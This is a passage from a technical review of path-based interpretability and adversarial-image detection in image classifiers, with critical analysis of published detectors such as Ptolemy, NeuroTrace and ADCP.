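| Chain | Product of weights | Change in input | Share of line active | Contribution |
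|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → A → C → y | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ → A → C → y | +1 | 4 | 1 | +4 |
| x₁ → B → C → y | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| x₂ → B → C → y | −1 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Sum | | | | 2 |

The sum matches the change in score, from 1 at the baseline to 3 at the image. The chains can also be summed by channel or by pixel. Those through A contribute +3 and those through B −1, while those from x₂ contribute +3.2. The sum for a pixel is always its Integrated Gradients score, and the sum for a channel is the quantity that Contribution Decomposition uses to find groups of channels.

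For x₂, the real network's gradient is 0, the pathway gradient is 1 and the contribution is 3.2. All three are correct because they measure different things. The real gradient is the effect of a small change to x₂ at the image, the pathway gradient is the effect of the same change with B held fixed, and the contribution is the amount that x₂ added on the way from a blank input to the image.

Liu and colleagues point out that the definition is mathematically equivalent to "influence paths", which earlier researchers used on language models. Their additions are the partial sums at every level and an exact search for the strongest chains.

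### Searching for the strongest chains

A network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.6 billion chains, and each further layer multiplies the number by 128. The search therefore works with the beginnings of chains, and discards most of them without completing them:

1. Working back from the output, compute for every neuron the largest effect that any continuation from it could have. Do this separately for each of the points on the line that approximate the integral.
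2. Combine this with the effect accumulated so far to get an upper limit on the contribution of any chain with a given beginning.
3. Extend the beginning with the highest limit by one neuron in every possible way, and compute the new limits. For a completed chain, use its exact contribution.
4. Whenever a completed chain is at the top of the list, return it. No other chain can be stronger, because even the upper limits of the rest are lower.

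The search ranks chains by size regardless of sign, so it finds chains that strongly oppose the prediction as well as chains that strongly support it. On a laptop, it found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ chains in a twelve-layer network in 11 minutes. But that run needed 80 gigabytes of memory, and the search is not guaranteed to stay fast on other networks. A less demanding search, which keeps only the most important neurons in each layer, had to list about 10,000 times as many chains as requested before it included all the strongest ones.

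Liu and colleagues report that in a network with three hidden layers, less than 0.1% of chains account for half of the output, compared with about 1% of connections and nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of chains. This is true of the percentages, but 0.1% of 1.6 billion chains is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons. A person could read a list of 13 neurons, but someone would have to group the chains again to make them readable.

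### Strong chains that cancel

The main finding is that an active neuron can have little effect on the score if its supporting and opposing influences nearly cancel. Liu and colleagues studied one such neuron in a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The neuron was strongly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". They split its influence into the 16,384 chains that run from it through the next two layers, and found that the supporting and opposing chains were both strong but almost cancelled each other out.

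They then measured cancellation for every neuron in the first hidden layer, with every combination of digit and class score. For each neuron, they added up the absolute values of its contributions and divided by the absolute value of their sum. A neuron with contributions of +5 and −4 has a ratio of 9. The ratio was about three times as large for chains as for the neuron's direct connections to the next layer, and networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same distribution. Other neurons had little net effect because all their chains were weak.

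Some increase is inevitable, because splitting a sum into smaller parts can expose cancellation, which raises the total size of the parts, and can never lower that total. For example, a connection that contributes +2 may consist of chains worth +5 and −3, whose sizes total 8, and no finer split could bring the total below 2. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the threefold increase comes from learning.

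The cancelling chains have measurable effects. Liu and colleagues replaced the signals along all the supporting chains of the neuron with their values for a black image, and did the same for the opposing chains. The changes in the score closely matched the summed contributions. The pattern also held when they changed the baseline from black to grey, white or the average digit, although on a few images nearly all chains changed sign.

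This is a problem for paths built by ranking neurons by their net contribution. The neuron would rank near the bottom for the digit 3 and probably be left out. That would remove both its support and its opposition, which may do no harm. But if a path includes such a neuron and drops some of the later neurons it feeds, the path can keep the support without the opposition, and the reduced network then computes something that the full network does not.

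Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They examined pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between image patches, in two different layers. Most of the output bypassed the heads in at least one of the two layers. Chains through a head in both layers contributed little in total, again because the supporting and opposing contributions were of similar size. The pattern varied between images of the same class and sometimes reversed sign. The researchers don't claim to know what these patterns mean.

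The remaining test used a three-layer convolutional network that predicts how cells in a mouse's retina respond to films. It has 16 channels in each of its two hidden layers, so each cell has only 256 chains of channels. For one cell, three of these chains reproduced the pattern of light it responded to, with a correlation of 0.95. Across 36 cells, the total size of the contributions was typically 6.2 times the net output. A second network trained from a different random start gave a very similar decomposition for the cell studied in most detail. Studies of routing paths have generally lacked this kind of check. However, the model matches the real cells only moderately, with a median correlation of 0.42 between predicted and recorded activity.

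The evidence for cancellation so far comes from small digit networks, one transformer and a model of the retina, none of which is a standard convolutional image classifier. Cancellation may well be common in standard classifiers such as VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

### Comparing normal and altered images on screen

An explanation can also compare two predictions, such as those for a photograph and its adversarial version. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) built AEVis, an interactive tool for this comparison. In each layer, it selects the channels that preserve the prediction, using activation times gradient to estimate the effect of removing a channel. An analyst looks for the layer where the paths of the two images separate, examines the channels in that layer, and then sees where in the picture a channel is active.

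The team did not rank channels by activation alone because, on a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active channel in a ResNet-101 detected the ball. When they selected channels by estimated effect, they got ones for the dog's ears and head, and not the one for the ball. They also got a channel for white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the analysts until they noticed that sheepdogs have a white stripe between their eyes.

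In the main case study, an attack made ResNet-101 classify a panda as a guenon monkey. The analyst compared eleven panda pictures with their altered versions. The activations for the two sets were almost identical in the early layers, separated sharply at one later layer and had nothing in common near the end. At the layer where they separated, a channel that detects black patches like a panda's ear was active on the normal images but not on the altered ones, and a channel for panda faces failed in the next layer. A channel for monkey faces responded to the top right corner of the altered picture, where a dark strip lay between two bright ones, much like a guenon's markings. On VGG-16, the same altered panda was classified as a beagle, apparently because its black ear activated a channel for dogs' noses.

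Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended paper with the same title, showed that such comparisons can mislead when an image has two or more equally good paths. In a small CIFAR-10 network, they found two paths for one picture of a deer. The paths used different channels, but both channels detected the deer's head. If the search happened to choose one channel for the normal image and the other for the altered one, the paths would seem to differ even though the network had detected the same thing.

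Optimising all the paths together often failed to preserve the predictions, so the revised method extracts them one after another. For each image, it learns a number between 0 and 1 for each channel and penalises differences from the paths already extracted for the other images. AEVis then draws the three paths as curves through the network, with the altered panda image's curve between those of the normal panda and the monkey. The distances between the curves show how similar the paths are.

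The penalty discourages differences, so any that remain are more credible. But it may also account for some of the similarity when the curves of the altered panda and the monkey come together, which makes that similarity weaker evidence. Extracting the same paths with several penalty strengths, and for unrelated images, would show how much of the similarity is due to the penalty.

*Bluff* (2020) is another interactive tool that compares the pathways of normal and attacked images and highlights the pathways that an attack exploits. *Bluff* and AEVis both help people form hypotheses about an attack, but these hypotheses still need to be tested. In the panda case, one could restore the ear channel's original activation in the altered image and check whether the network predicts "panda" again. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023)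 comes closer to such a test by changing the activations of individual neurons to estimate how much each one contributes to an attack's effect.

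## Detecting adversarial images by their paths

A detector has to decide whether to trust the network's prediction for a single image, without the original for comparison. Wang and colleagues observed in 2018 that an adversarial image has nearly the same path as the original image in the early layers, but that its path resembles those of the wrong class in the late layers. Path-based detectors rely on this observation.

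### Where the paths separate

Wang and colleagues learned gates for altered images and compared them, layer by layer, with the gates of the original image and of 50 images from the wrong class. One attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a "car wheel". In deeper layers, the altered image's gates correlated less with those of the original and more closely resembled those of real car wheels. An untargeted attack that made the network choose "borzoi", a dog breed, showed a similar trend. When the target was "tiger cat", the paths hardly separated, because those of tabby and tiger cats already overlap so much.

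Any successful attack would produce this pattern at the first and last layers. The first layers receive almost the same pixels, so their outputs hardly change, and the last layer must favour the wrong class. Gate learning strengthens the effect at the last layer because it looks for gates that preserve the network's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. The layers in between are more informative. One of the experts who advised on AEVis asked whether there were critical "diverging points" or whether the difference built up layer by layer. In the panda example that Liu, Liu and colleagues studied, the paths separated sharply at one layer, whereas Wang and colleagues describe a divergence that grows with depth. A handful of examples can't show which is more common.

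A detector can't measure this divergence directly, because it doesn't have the original image. It has to find a mismatch within the path, or between the path and the predicted class. If the wrong class is close to the true one, there may be little mismatch to find.

### Classifiers trained on gates

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones, using the gates of all layers as one list. They trained it on 1, 5 or 10 ImageNet images per class, each paired with an adversarial version, and tested it on 1,000 other images and their adversarial versions. The table gives the AUC for three standard classifiers that combine many decision trees.

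| Classifier | 1 training image per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| AdaBoost | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.904 |

An earlier method based on detecting inconsistent features had a reported score of 0.847. Training on ten times as much data raised the classifiers' scores by at most 0.025, so they evidently learn most of what they can from the first thousand pairs.

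All of these attacks were targeted, with the targets chosen by randomly reshuffling the 1,000 classes. A random target is rarely similar to the true class, so the test covers the attacks that paths should detect best. Wang and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because most of them change the prediction to a similar class, and the team had found the paths of similar classes hard to tell apart. An attacker who only wants the prediction to be wrong would have no reason to avoid similar classes.

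The attack was also fairly strong. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by 0.1, about three times the common limit of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise noise. One could test this by adding random noise of the same size to normal images and keeping those that the network still classifies correctly. A detector of misrouted images should classify these as normal.

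### The top class and the runner-up

Qiu and colleagues use the effective path and compare it with two class paths instead of one. Their score has the form

$$S = \sum_{l} \left( u_l\, s_l - v_l\, t_l \right)$$

where s_l is the image-class similarity in layer l for the predicted class, and t_l is the corresponding similarity for the class with the second-highest score. Training sets the weights u_l and v_l, and a low S marks an image as adversarial.

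For example, a normal cat image might have a similarity of 0.95 to the cat path and 0.60 to the path of the runner-up, dog. An attack might make dog the prediction and cat the runner-up, with similarities of 0.75 to the dog path and 0.85 to the cat path. With a single layer and both weights equal to 1, the score would fall from 0.35 to −0.10. The similarity to the top class alone would fall only from 0.95 to 0.75, so subtracting the runner-up's similarity more than doubles the drop.

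Qiu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, 0.82 to 0.86 on AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 on ResNet-50 against untargeted attacks. Against a targeted attack, the AUC was 0.94. One would expect a higher AUC for the targeted attack if its wrong class was usually further from the true one.

The second term helps because the runner-up for an adversarial image is often the true class. Some attacks, such as DeepFool, almost guarantee this. DeepFool tries to move an image across the boundary where the true class and a wrong one have equal scores, and just past that boundary the true class is still a close second.

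The network's output is enough to show when a second class is close to the top one, without computing a path. Gan and colleagues note that Carlini-Wagner images have low confidence in the top class and similar confidence in the second. A detector that flagged images with nearly equal top probabilities would catch many of them, but it would also flag normal images that are hard to classify. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes such output-based scores as useful baselines that need no additional feature extractor but may miss adversarial images that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

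Paths could help most in detecting those confident mistakes. A targeted attack that continues after the prediction has changed can push the wrong class's probability close to 1, and the true class may then no longer be second. To measure what the path adds, an experiment could compare a detector trained on the top two probabilities with one trained on both those probabilities and the path similarities, and report the results separately for confident and unconfident mistakes.

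### Ptolemy without the runner-up

Ptolemy compares an image's path only with the class path for the predicted class. A random forest of 100 trees then uses the similarity to classify the image as normal or adversarial. Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy on AlexNet with ImageNet and on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, using five attacks (FGSM, BIM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) and equal numbers of normal and adversarial images.

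On AlexNet, the variants that trace backwards had an AUC up to 0.02 higher than the effective path detector and up to 0.1 higher than learned gates. The forward variant was 0.03 below the effective path detector but 0.06 above learned gates. On ResNet-18, all variants beat learned gates by 0.14 to 0.16 and either beat the effective path detector or came within 0.01 of it. On ResNet-50, the most careful variant had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.898 for the effective path detector.

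A difference of 0.002 is too small to favour either method. Both select neurons by the same rule, but only the effective path detector uses the runner-up, so the runner-up term may not be essential, at least when a random forest replaces the linear score. The two detectors also differ in whether they record neurons or connections, so only a test that removed the runner-up term and changed nothing else could show whether it is needed.

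The choice of attacks seems to affect these figures more than the choice of detector. Ptolemy's best AUC on AlexNet was 0.94, at most 0.02 above the effective path detector's, so the latter must have scored at least 0.92. Qiu and colleagues had measured only 0.82 to 0.86 for the effective path detector on AlexNet with untargeted attacks. A gap of a few hundredths between detectors from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

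Gan and colleagues also compared Ptolemy with DeepFense, which checks a prediction with up to 16 additional networks. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, even Ptolemy's least accurate variant beat the largest version of DeepFense by 0.11 on average. On a DenseNet, Ptolemy detected every adversarial image with no false alarms, while an earlier method detected 96% with a false alarm rate of 3.8%.

### Most of the path adds little

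Tracing only AlexNet's last three layers is enough to detect adversarial images, and Gan and colleagues report a similar trend for ResNet-18. This finding matters for more than speed, because AlexNet's last three layers are fully connected. A trace limited to them selects among the outputs of the last of the five convolutional layers but never passes through a convolutional filter.

The useful mismatch seems to lie in the late layers, where the adversarial image follows the wrong class's path imperfectly. Early layers probably add little because all classes use much the same features there, so nearly every image gets a high similarity. This fits poorly with the idea that the detector mainly relies on an image starting as a cat and ending as a car wheel, since the early layers would then supply half the signal.

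If the last few layers are enough, a detector might not need a path. It could measure how far the activations of those layers are from the average for the predicted class, which takes only one forward pass. A path detector would have to beat this simpler method to justify the extra computation.

### Predicting the class from the path

Zhang and colleagues describe each image by a list of NNSlicer's tallies, one per connection, and train a decision tree to predict the image's class from that list. If the tree and the network disagree about a new image, the detector flags the image as adversarial. The tree learns only from normal images, whereas the detectors of Wang and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues need adversarial examples for training. That is a weakness because an attacker can always switch to a kind the detector wasn't trained on.

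The experiment used a ten-layer ResNet, the CIFAR-10 dataset and 10,000 normal training images. Each of 17 attacks altered 500 images, and the test included the altered images that fooled the network and their originals. The comparison methods trained the same kind of tree on effective paths or directly on the network's activations.

| What the tree learns from | Adversarial images caught | Alarms that were correct | Normal images flagged |
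|---|---|---|---|
| NNSlicer's tallies | 100% | 83% | about a fifth |
| Effective paths | 100% | 67% | about half |
| Activations | 62% | 63% | over a third |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the test paired each adversarial image with one normal image. NNSlicer's false alarms would be a bigger problem if adversarial images were rarer than in this test, where they make up half of the images. If only 100 of 10,000 images were adversarial, the detector would catch all 100 but also flag about 2,000 normal ones, so about one alarm in 21 would be correct.

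The hardest case was an attack that changes a single pixel. The tree for effective paths flagged every normal image as adversarial, and NNSlicer's tree flagged about 54%. The normal images here were those whose prediction one pixel could change, so they were probably borderline cases on which any other classifier would often disagree with the network. The results for effective paths also don't apply to the detector of Qiu and colleagues, which uses similarities to class paths instead of a decision tree.

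The perfect detection rate is surprising. A tree that guessed at random among ten classes would match the network's wrong answer about one time in ten, and the detector would miss those images. Catching every image means the tree almost never chose the same wrong class as the network under any of the 17 attacks.

This is even more puzzling because NNSlicer traces back from the output of the predicted class, so the final connections in a slice identify the prediction. A tree that used them would repeat the network's answer and never flag an image as adversarial. The results show that the tree didn't do this, but not which connections it used. Retraining it on one layer at a time would show which layers lead it to disagree with the network.

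### Following class averages through the layers

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, also compare an image with its class layer by layer, but they don't select any neurons. Their "feature path" is the complete list of activations after each block of a ResNet. The method works as follows:

1. In each layer, average the activations of all training images of a class, and scale the result to length 1. This is the class centre.
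2. For a new image, compute the cosine similarity between its activations and every class centre in each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.
3. For each class, combine the similarities from the different layers into a weighted sum. Leave out the last layers, where images cluster so tightly around a class centre that similarity is always high.
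4. Take the highest sum over all classes. If it is below a threshold, treat the image as adversarial.

A normal cat image might have similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 to the cat centres in three layers, which average 0.85. An altered one might have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 to the cat centres and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 to the dog centres. Both sets average 0.6, so the image doesn't stay close to any class through all three layers. The detector would flag it, because the average is below the threshold of 0.6855 that the study chose for both of its networks.

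On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report that they detected 80.28% of adversarial images on a ResNet-20 and reached a detection accuracy of 82.8% on a standard ResNet-18. The attack, an improved version of PGD called AutoPGD, could change each pixel by at most 8/255. They then reclassified each flagged image by finding the nearest class centre at each of three middle layers and taking a vote.

| Method | ResNet-20, normal images | ResNet-20, adversarial images | ResNet-18, normal images | ResNet-18, adversarial images |
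|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.03% | 4.91% | 92.24% | 4.90% |
| Network trained on adversarial images | 77.64% | 52.94% | 78.48% | 50.74% |
| Feature paths | 82.77% | 44.17% | 80.01% | 46.10% |

The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but the table implies a minimum. Accuracy on normal images fell by 9.3 points on ResNet-20 and 12.2 points on ResNet-18. Only flagged images get a new label, so the detector must have flagged at least those percentages of normal images. The true rates are probably higher, since some flagged images would have kept their correct label.

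Sun and colleagues set the threshold where it best separated normal from adversarial images, and chose the middle layers by their accuracy on adversarial images. Neither choice is possible when the attack is unknown, although they present the method as needing no prior information about attacks.

The middle layers support the pattern that Wang and colleagues saw in their few examples. In each of three middle layers of the ResNet-20, the nearest class centre was the true one for over 35% of adversarial images, compared with 10% by chance and 5% for the network's own predictions. Information about the true class therefore often remains well into a network that misclassifies the image. This differs from the AlexNet result, where layers before the last three added little. Averages may preserve more of what distinguishes classes in the middle of a network because they keep the strength of each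 activation, whereas a class path built as a union records only whether a neuron was ever selected.

### Graphs of active channels

Other detectors treat the path as a graph and use a second model to find abnormal graphs. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023) builds its graph with relevance propagation, keeps only some of the connections and computes statistics from them. CIGA selects the important neurons in the same way, but trains one-class classifiers on normal images only.

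NeuroTrace feeds its graphs to a graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's values with those of its neighbours. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on 800 normal and 800 adversarial images per attack, using a ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10. The AUC was between 0.994 and 0.9998 for six attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 89% to 99% of adversarial images. This measure is more useful than the AUC where attacks are rare.

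These figures are among the highest for path-like detectors, but the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is almost ten times Sun and colleagues' limit of 8/255. Changes of this size are usually easy to see, so a detector that only measured noise might do nearly as well.

The graphs may also carry little information about routing. They had 2,330 nodes on average for each of three attacks, and the average number of connections differed by less than 0.2% across the attacks. This suggests that the activation threshold removed almost nothing and that every image had nearly the same graph. If so, the detector must rely mainly on the values stored at each node, which are the mean, size and sparsity of a channel's activations. Ben Hmida and colleagues leave separating the effects of node values and connections to future work.

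They also tested the detector on unfamiliar attacks. After training only on white-box attacks, it was 98.33% accurate on each of three black-box attacks, which don't use the network's internal workings. After training only on black-box attacks, it was between 96.67% and 100% accurate on white-box attacks. This is better evidence than a test on familiar attacks, but the percentages are all consistent with a test set of only 30 normal and 30 adversarial images per attack. A detector that catches 90% of adversarial images would catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

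NeuroTrace detected 98.3% to 99.75% of adversarial images, compared with 90.0% to 99.5% for CIGA. NeuroTrace had an advantage because it was trained on examples of attacks, while CIGA was trained only on normal images. Ben Hmida and colleagues didn't compare NeuroTrace with detectors that don't use graphs or test it against adaptive attacks.

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) extends the idea to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. It uses 10,000 training images from CIFAR-100 to find groups of neurons across 16 layers that tend to fire together. A simple classifier then uses the firing patterns of these groups to separate normal from adversarial images.

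All these detectors are tied to the network they monitor. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that replacing the network can change both the number of values a detector receives and their usual range, and proposes a way to adapt an existing detector to a new network. For a detector based on class paths, even retraining the same network from a different random initialization would require extracting every class path again, because its channels would have different roles.

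## Whether path detectors hold up outside their first tests

A detector can do well in its designers' own experiments and still miss an unfamiliar attack, an image of something the network never learned to recognise, or an ordinary photograph that the network misclassifies. Qiu and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks by adding attacks to the detectors' training set one at a time and measuring the AUC on all attacks after each addition. Their effective-path detector worked well even on attacks that were not yet in the training set. A linear detector trained on gates did worse on untargeted attacks, and its AUC on targeted attacks rose abruptly once the training set included them. The gate detector did slightly better only on adversarial patches and random images, and only compared with the linear version of the effective-path detector.

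Qiu and colleagues designed one of the two methods, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing. Zhao and colleagues published such a comparison in 2025, along with a competing detector of their own.

### Chains selected for detection

Their detector, ADCP (Anomaly Detection based on Critical Paths), uses 21 chains per class, each with one neuron per layer. In a five-layer network, a chain therefore describes an image with five activations. For each chain, Zhao and colleagues fit a one-class model to the activations xᵢ of the class's n training images. It looks for a small sphere, with centre a and radius R, that encloses most of these points:

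$$\min_{R,a,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_i - a\rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The number ξᵢ allows point i to lie outside the sphere, but with a penalty. A smaller ν increases the penalty, which makes the sphere larger. In practice, a Gaussian kernel replaces the plain distance so that the boundary can bend around the data. An image far outside the boundary gets a low score.

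The search for each chain uses 5,000 random mutations. The 21 models for a new image's predicted class vote on whether the image is normal. If they disagree, the median score among the majority becomes the final score. Detection improved most between one and three chains and had levelled off by 21.

Zhao and colleagues compared ADCP with five earlier detectors that don't use paths, across five networks and five attacks. ADCP came first in 11 of the 25 tests and second in eight. It was weakest on a ResNet-20 trained on house numbers, where its AUC was 0.91 to 0.93 for three of the attacks. Feature squeezing, which checks whether simple changes to the image alter the prediction, scored at least 0.98 on the same attacks.

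The main weakness of the design is that the search for chains requires examples of the anomalies they are supposed to detect. In the main experiment, the search used 200 altered images per class from each of the five attacks (400 for house numbers), along with normal images from the test set. It can therefore favour chains that happen to suit those attacks and images. Zhao and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds on test images, so that 95% of the normal ones pass. This is less serious because they report the share of anomalies caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which fixes the threshold in the same way.

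A second version of ADCP used only FGSM images in its search. On a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 31% of Carlini-Wagner images, compared with 85% for the first version, and the share of DeepFool images it caught fell by nearly as much.

The preparation time is also unclear. On this network, 5,000 mutations took 5.4 hours, while extracting an effective path for every training image would take 14 days. But Zhao and colleagues describe the ADCP time as the time to find one chain. With 21 chains for each of ten classes, finding all 210 one after another would take about 48 days.

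### The re-test of effective-path similarity

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effective-path detector's similarity score on the same images. In a separate test, they drew 21 chains at random from the class paths of two other methods, the effective path and Neuron Path Coverage, and scored them with ADCP's one-class models and vote. The table gives the AUC for the ResNet-44.

| Attack | Effective-path similarity | Random chains from effective paths | Random chains from Neuron Path Coverage | ADCP, chains chosen with FGSM only | ADCP, chains chosen with all five attacks |
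|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| JSMA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| DeepFool | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The AUCs of random chains from the two path methods differ by at most 0.024 across all 25 combinations of network and attack, even though the methods select neurons by different rules. On FGSM, chains from the effective path detect almost everything, while similarity to the same kind of path detects little. The activation values therefore seem to matter more than which path supplies the neurons.

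The comparison lacks a control with 21 chains drawn at random from the whole network. Class paths may cover so many channels in each layer that drawing from them is nearly the same as drawing from the whole network. Zhao and colleagues compared the best evolved chain with the best of the random chains that the search started from. The evolved chain was better at detecting attacks and unfamiliar images, but often no better at detecting noise. That comparison used one chain at a time, so it doesn't show how well 21 random chains would do together.

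Choosing chains with FGSM helped little against attacks unlike FGSM. On all five networks, these chains and the random ones from effective paths were within 0.02 of each other for JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. ADCP's large lead on the last two attacks in the table therefore depends on including those attacks in the search. In another experiment, however, the search used unfamiliar photographs instead of attacks, and the resulting chains detected attacks on CIFAR-10 networks only slightly less well in most cases, though much less well in a few. The choice of anomalies evidently matters, but how closely they resemble the attack doesn't predict how well the chains will detect it.

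Similarity detected some attacks better than random chains did, which the averages don't show. On the ResNet-20 for house numbers, it scored 0.89 to 0.98 on JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for random chains. It did badly mainly on FGSM and PGD. Zhao and colleagues argue that an image the network classifies with high confidence has a path like that of a normal image. This fits the results, because PGD can produce confident mistakes, whereas DeepFool stops near the decision boundary.

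The re-test may not reproduce the original detector faithfully. It used code from a project at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). *DeepDataProfiler* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that the project adapted the work of Qiu and colleagues to build graphs "similar to effective paths" and so make a network's decisions easier to understand. PNNL's documentation gives four definitions of a neuron, and the choice could affect the result. The software accepts only PyTorch models, but Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments in Keras, so they presumably had to convert either the networks or the code. Their description of the similarity score doesn't mention the runner-up class or the learned layer weights, both of which the original detector used.

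On LeNet, the re-test gave results similar to the original ones. Its AUC was 0.93 to 0.98 for the four attacks that both groups tried, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for Qiu and colleagues. A faulty reimplementation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low scores on deeper networks, but those scores don't show how well the original detector would have done on those networks.

### Unfamiliar pictures, noise and fooling images

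A classifier has to choose one of its classes even if the picture belongs to none of them. Such a picture is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data, for example a house number shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Researchers make a fooling image by evolving a meaningless pattern until the network classifies it with high confidence.

The simplest way to detect such images is to flag those for which the network gives its top class a low probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established this as the standard baseline. It found the probability useful for ranking images but warned against reading it as a direct measure of confidence, since wrong answers can also have high probabilities. Zhao and colleagues include this baseline in their tests of ADCP. They report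 it separately from the re-test of effective paths, but both sets of figures cover the same networks and images. The AUCs below are again for the ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Abnormal images | Top-class probability | Effective-path similarity | Random chains from effective paths | ADCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (small photographs from ImageNet) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
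| House numbers | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Uniform noise | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fooling images | 0.73 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that effective-path similarity is ineffective on out-of-distribution images and invalid for fooling images. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because similarity had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.98 across 18 out-of-distribution tests with five networks. But the top-class probability did better in 17 of those tests and doesn't require computing a path. On fooling images, similarity was no better than chance on any network, with an AUC of 0.42 to 0.54, and it detected fewer than one in ten at a 5% false-alarm rate.

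Part of the reason may be that the effective path ignores the size of activations. If every activation in a layer doubles, the next neuron's value also doubles (ignoring the constant that many neurons add), and so does the target set by the coverage threshold, so the trace selects the same inputs. An image can therefore drive a class's usual neurons to extreme values and still follow the class's path perfectly. ADCP's one-class models would detect this because they compare the values themselves.

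That would also explain why random chains from effective paths beat the top-class probability in all 18 out-of-distribution tests, even though nobody had used abnormal images to select them. Activations inside the network clearly contain information about unfamiliar images that the top-class probability lacks, but the evidence that a path is needed to extract it is much weaker.

Qiu and colleagues had reported better results on meaningless images. Their detector recognised 93.85% of randomly generated images on LeNet and had an AUC of 0.91 on AlexNet. In the re-test on LeNet, similarity detected 71% of Gaussian-noise images but only 11% of uniform-noise images. The two LeNet results are hard to compare because Qiu and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate for theirs, and their detector also used learned weights and the runner-up class. Random images are also an easier test than fooling images,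 which are adjusted to produce a confident prediction.

### Ordinary mistakes

Most of a deployed classifier's errors occur on ordinary images of familiar kinds of objects, with no attacker involved. For example, the network may classify a normal photograph of a cat as a dog. Path detectors have less information for catching these errors than one might expect.

An adversarial image of a cat still looks like a cat, so early layers can respond to cat features while late layers favour another class. In an unaltered image that the network mistakes for a dog, the cat may have a dog-like muzzle, an unusual pose or a dog's basket behind it, and every layer may respond to these features as usual. The trace starts from the "dog" score and follows the inputs that raised it, which may be the same ones that raise it for real dogs. The image's similarity to the dog path would then be close to 1, and the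 detector would accept the wrong answer.

Xie and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can fail. An image may trigger unknown logic, where its path resembles none from training, or incorrect logic, as when an image of a dog follows the path for cats. Comparing an image's path with that of the predicted class can reveal unknown logic but will tend to miss incorrect logic. The researchers also found that path coverage generally rises as a test set includes more natural errors, which suggests that some errors have unusual paths. But they measured coverage over whole sets of 1,000 images, so the result can't show how many individual errors a detector would catch.

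For incorrect logic, it may be more useful to compare the classes with one another. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) calculates how often each neuron is active on images of each class. An image could most easily follow another class's usual path when the two classes have very similar frequencies. Developers can use this comparison to identify pairs of classes at risk of confusion in advance, but not to find which images the network has confused.

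The most direct measurement comes from a simpler method related to path detectors. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are on or off in a layer close to the output. For each class, they store every pattern produced by a correctly classified training image. They add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons, and call the result the class's comfort zone. A new image triggers an alarm if its pattern lies outside the comfort zone of its predicted class.

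Storing each pattern separately preserves which neurons were active together, and a union loses this information. If one training image activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates 3 and 4, the union also accepts an image that activates 1 and 4, whereas the comfort zone with γ = 0 rejects it.

On handwritten digits, the monitored layer had 40 neurons and the network misclassified 1.19% of the test images, or 119 out of 10,000. The published percentages give these counts:

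| Differences allowed (γ) | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 41 |

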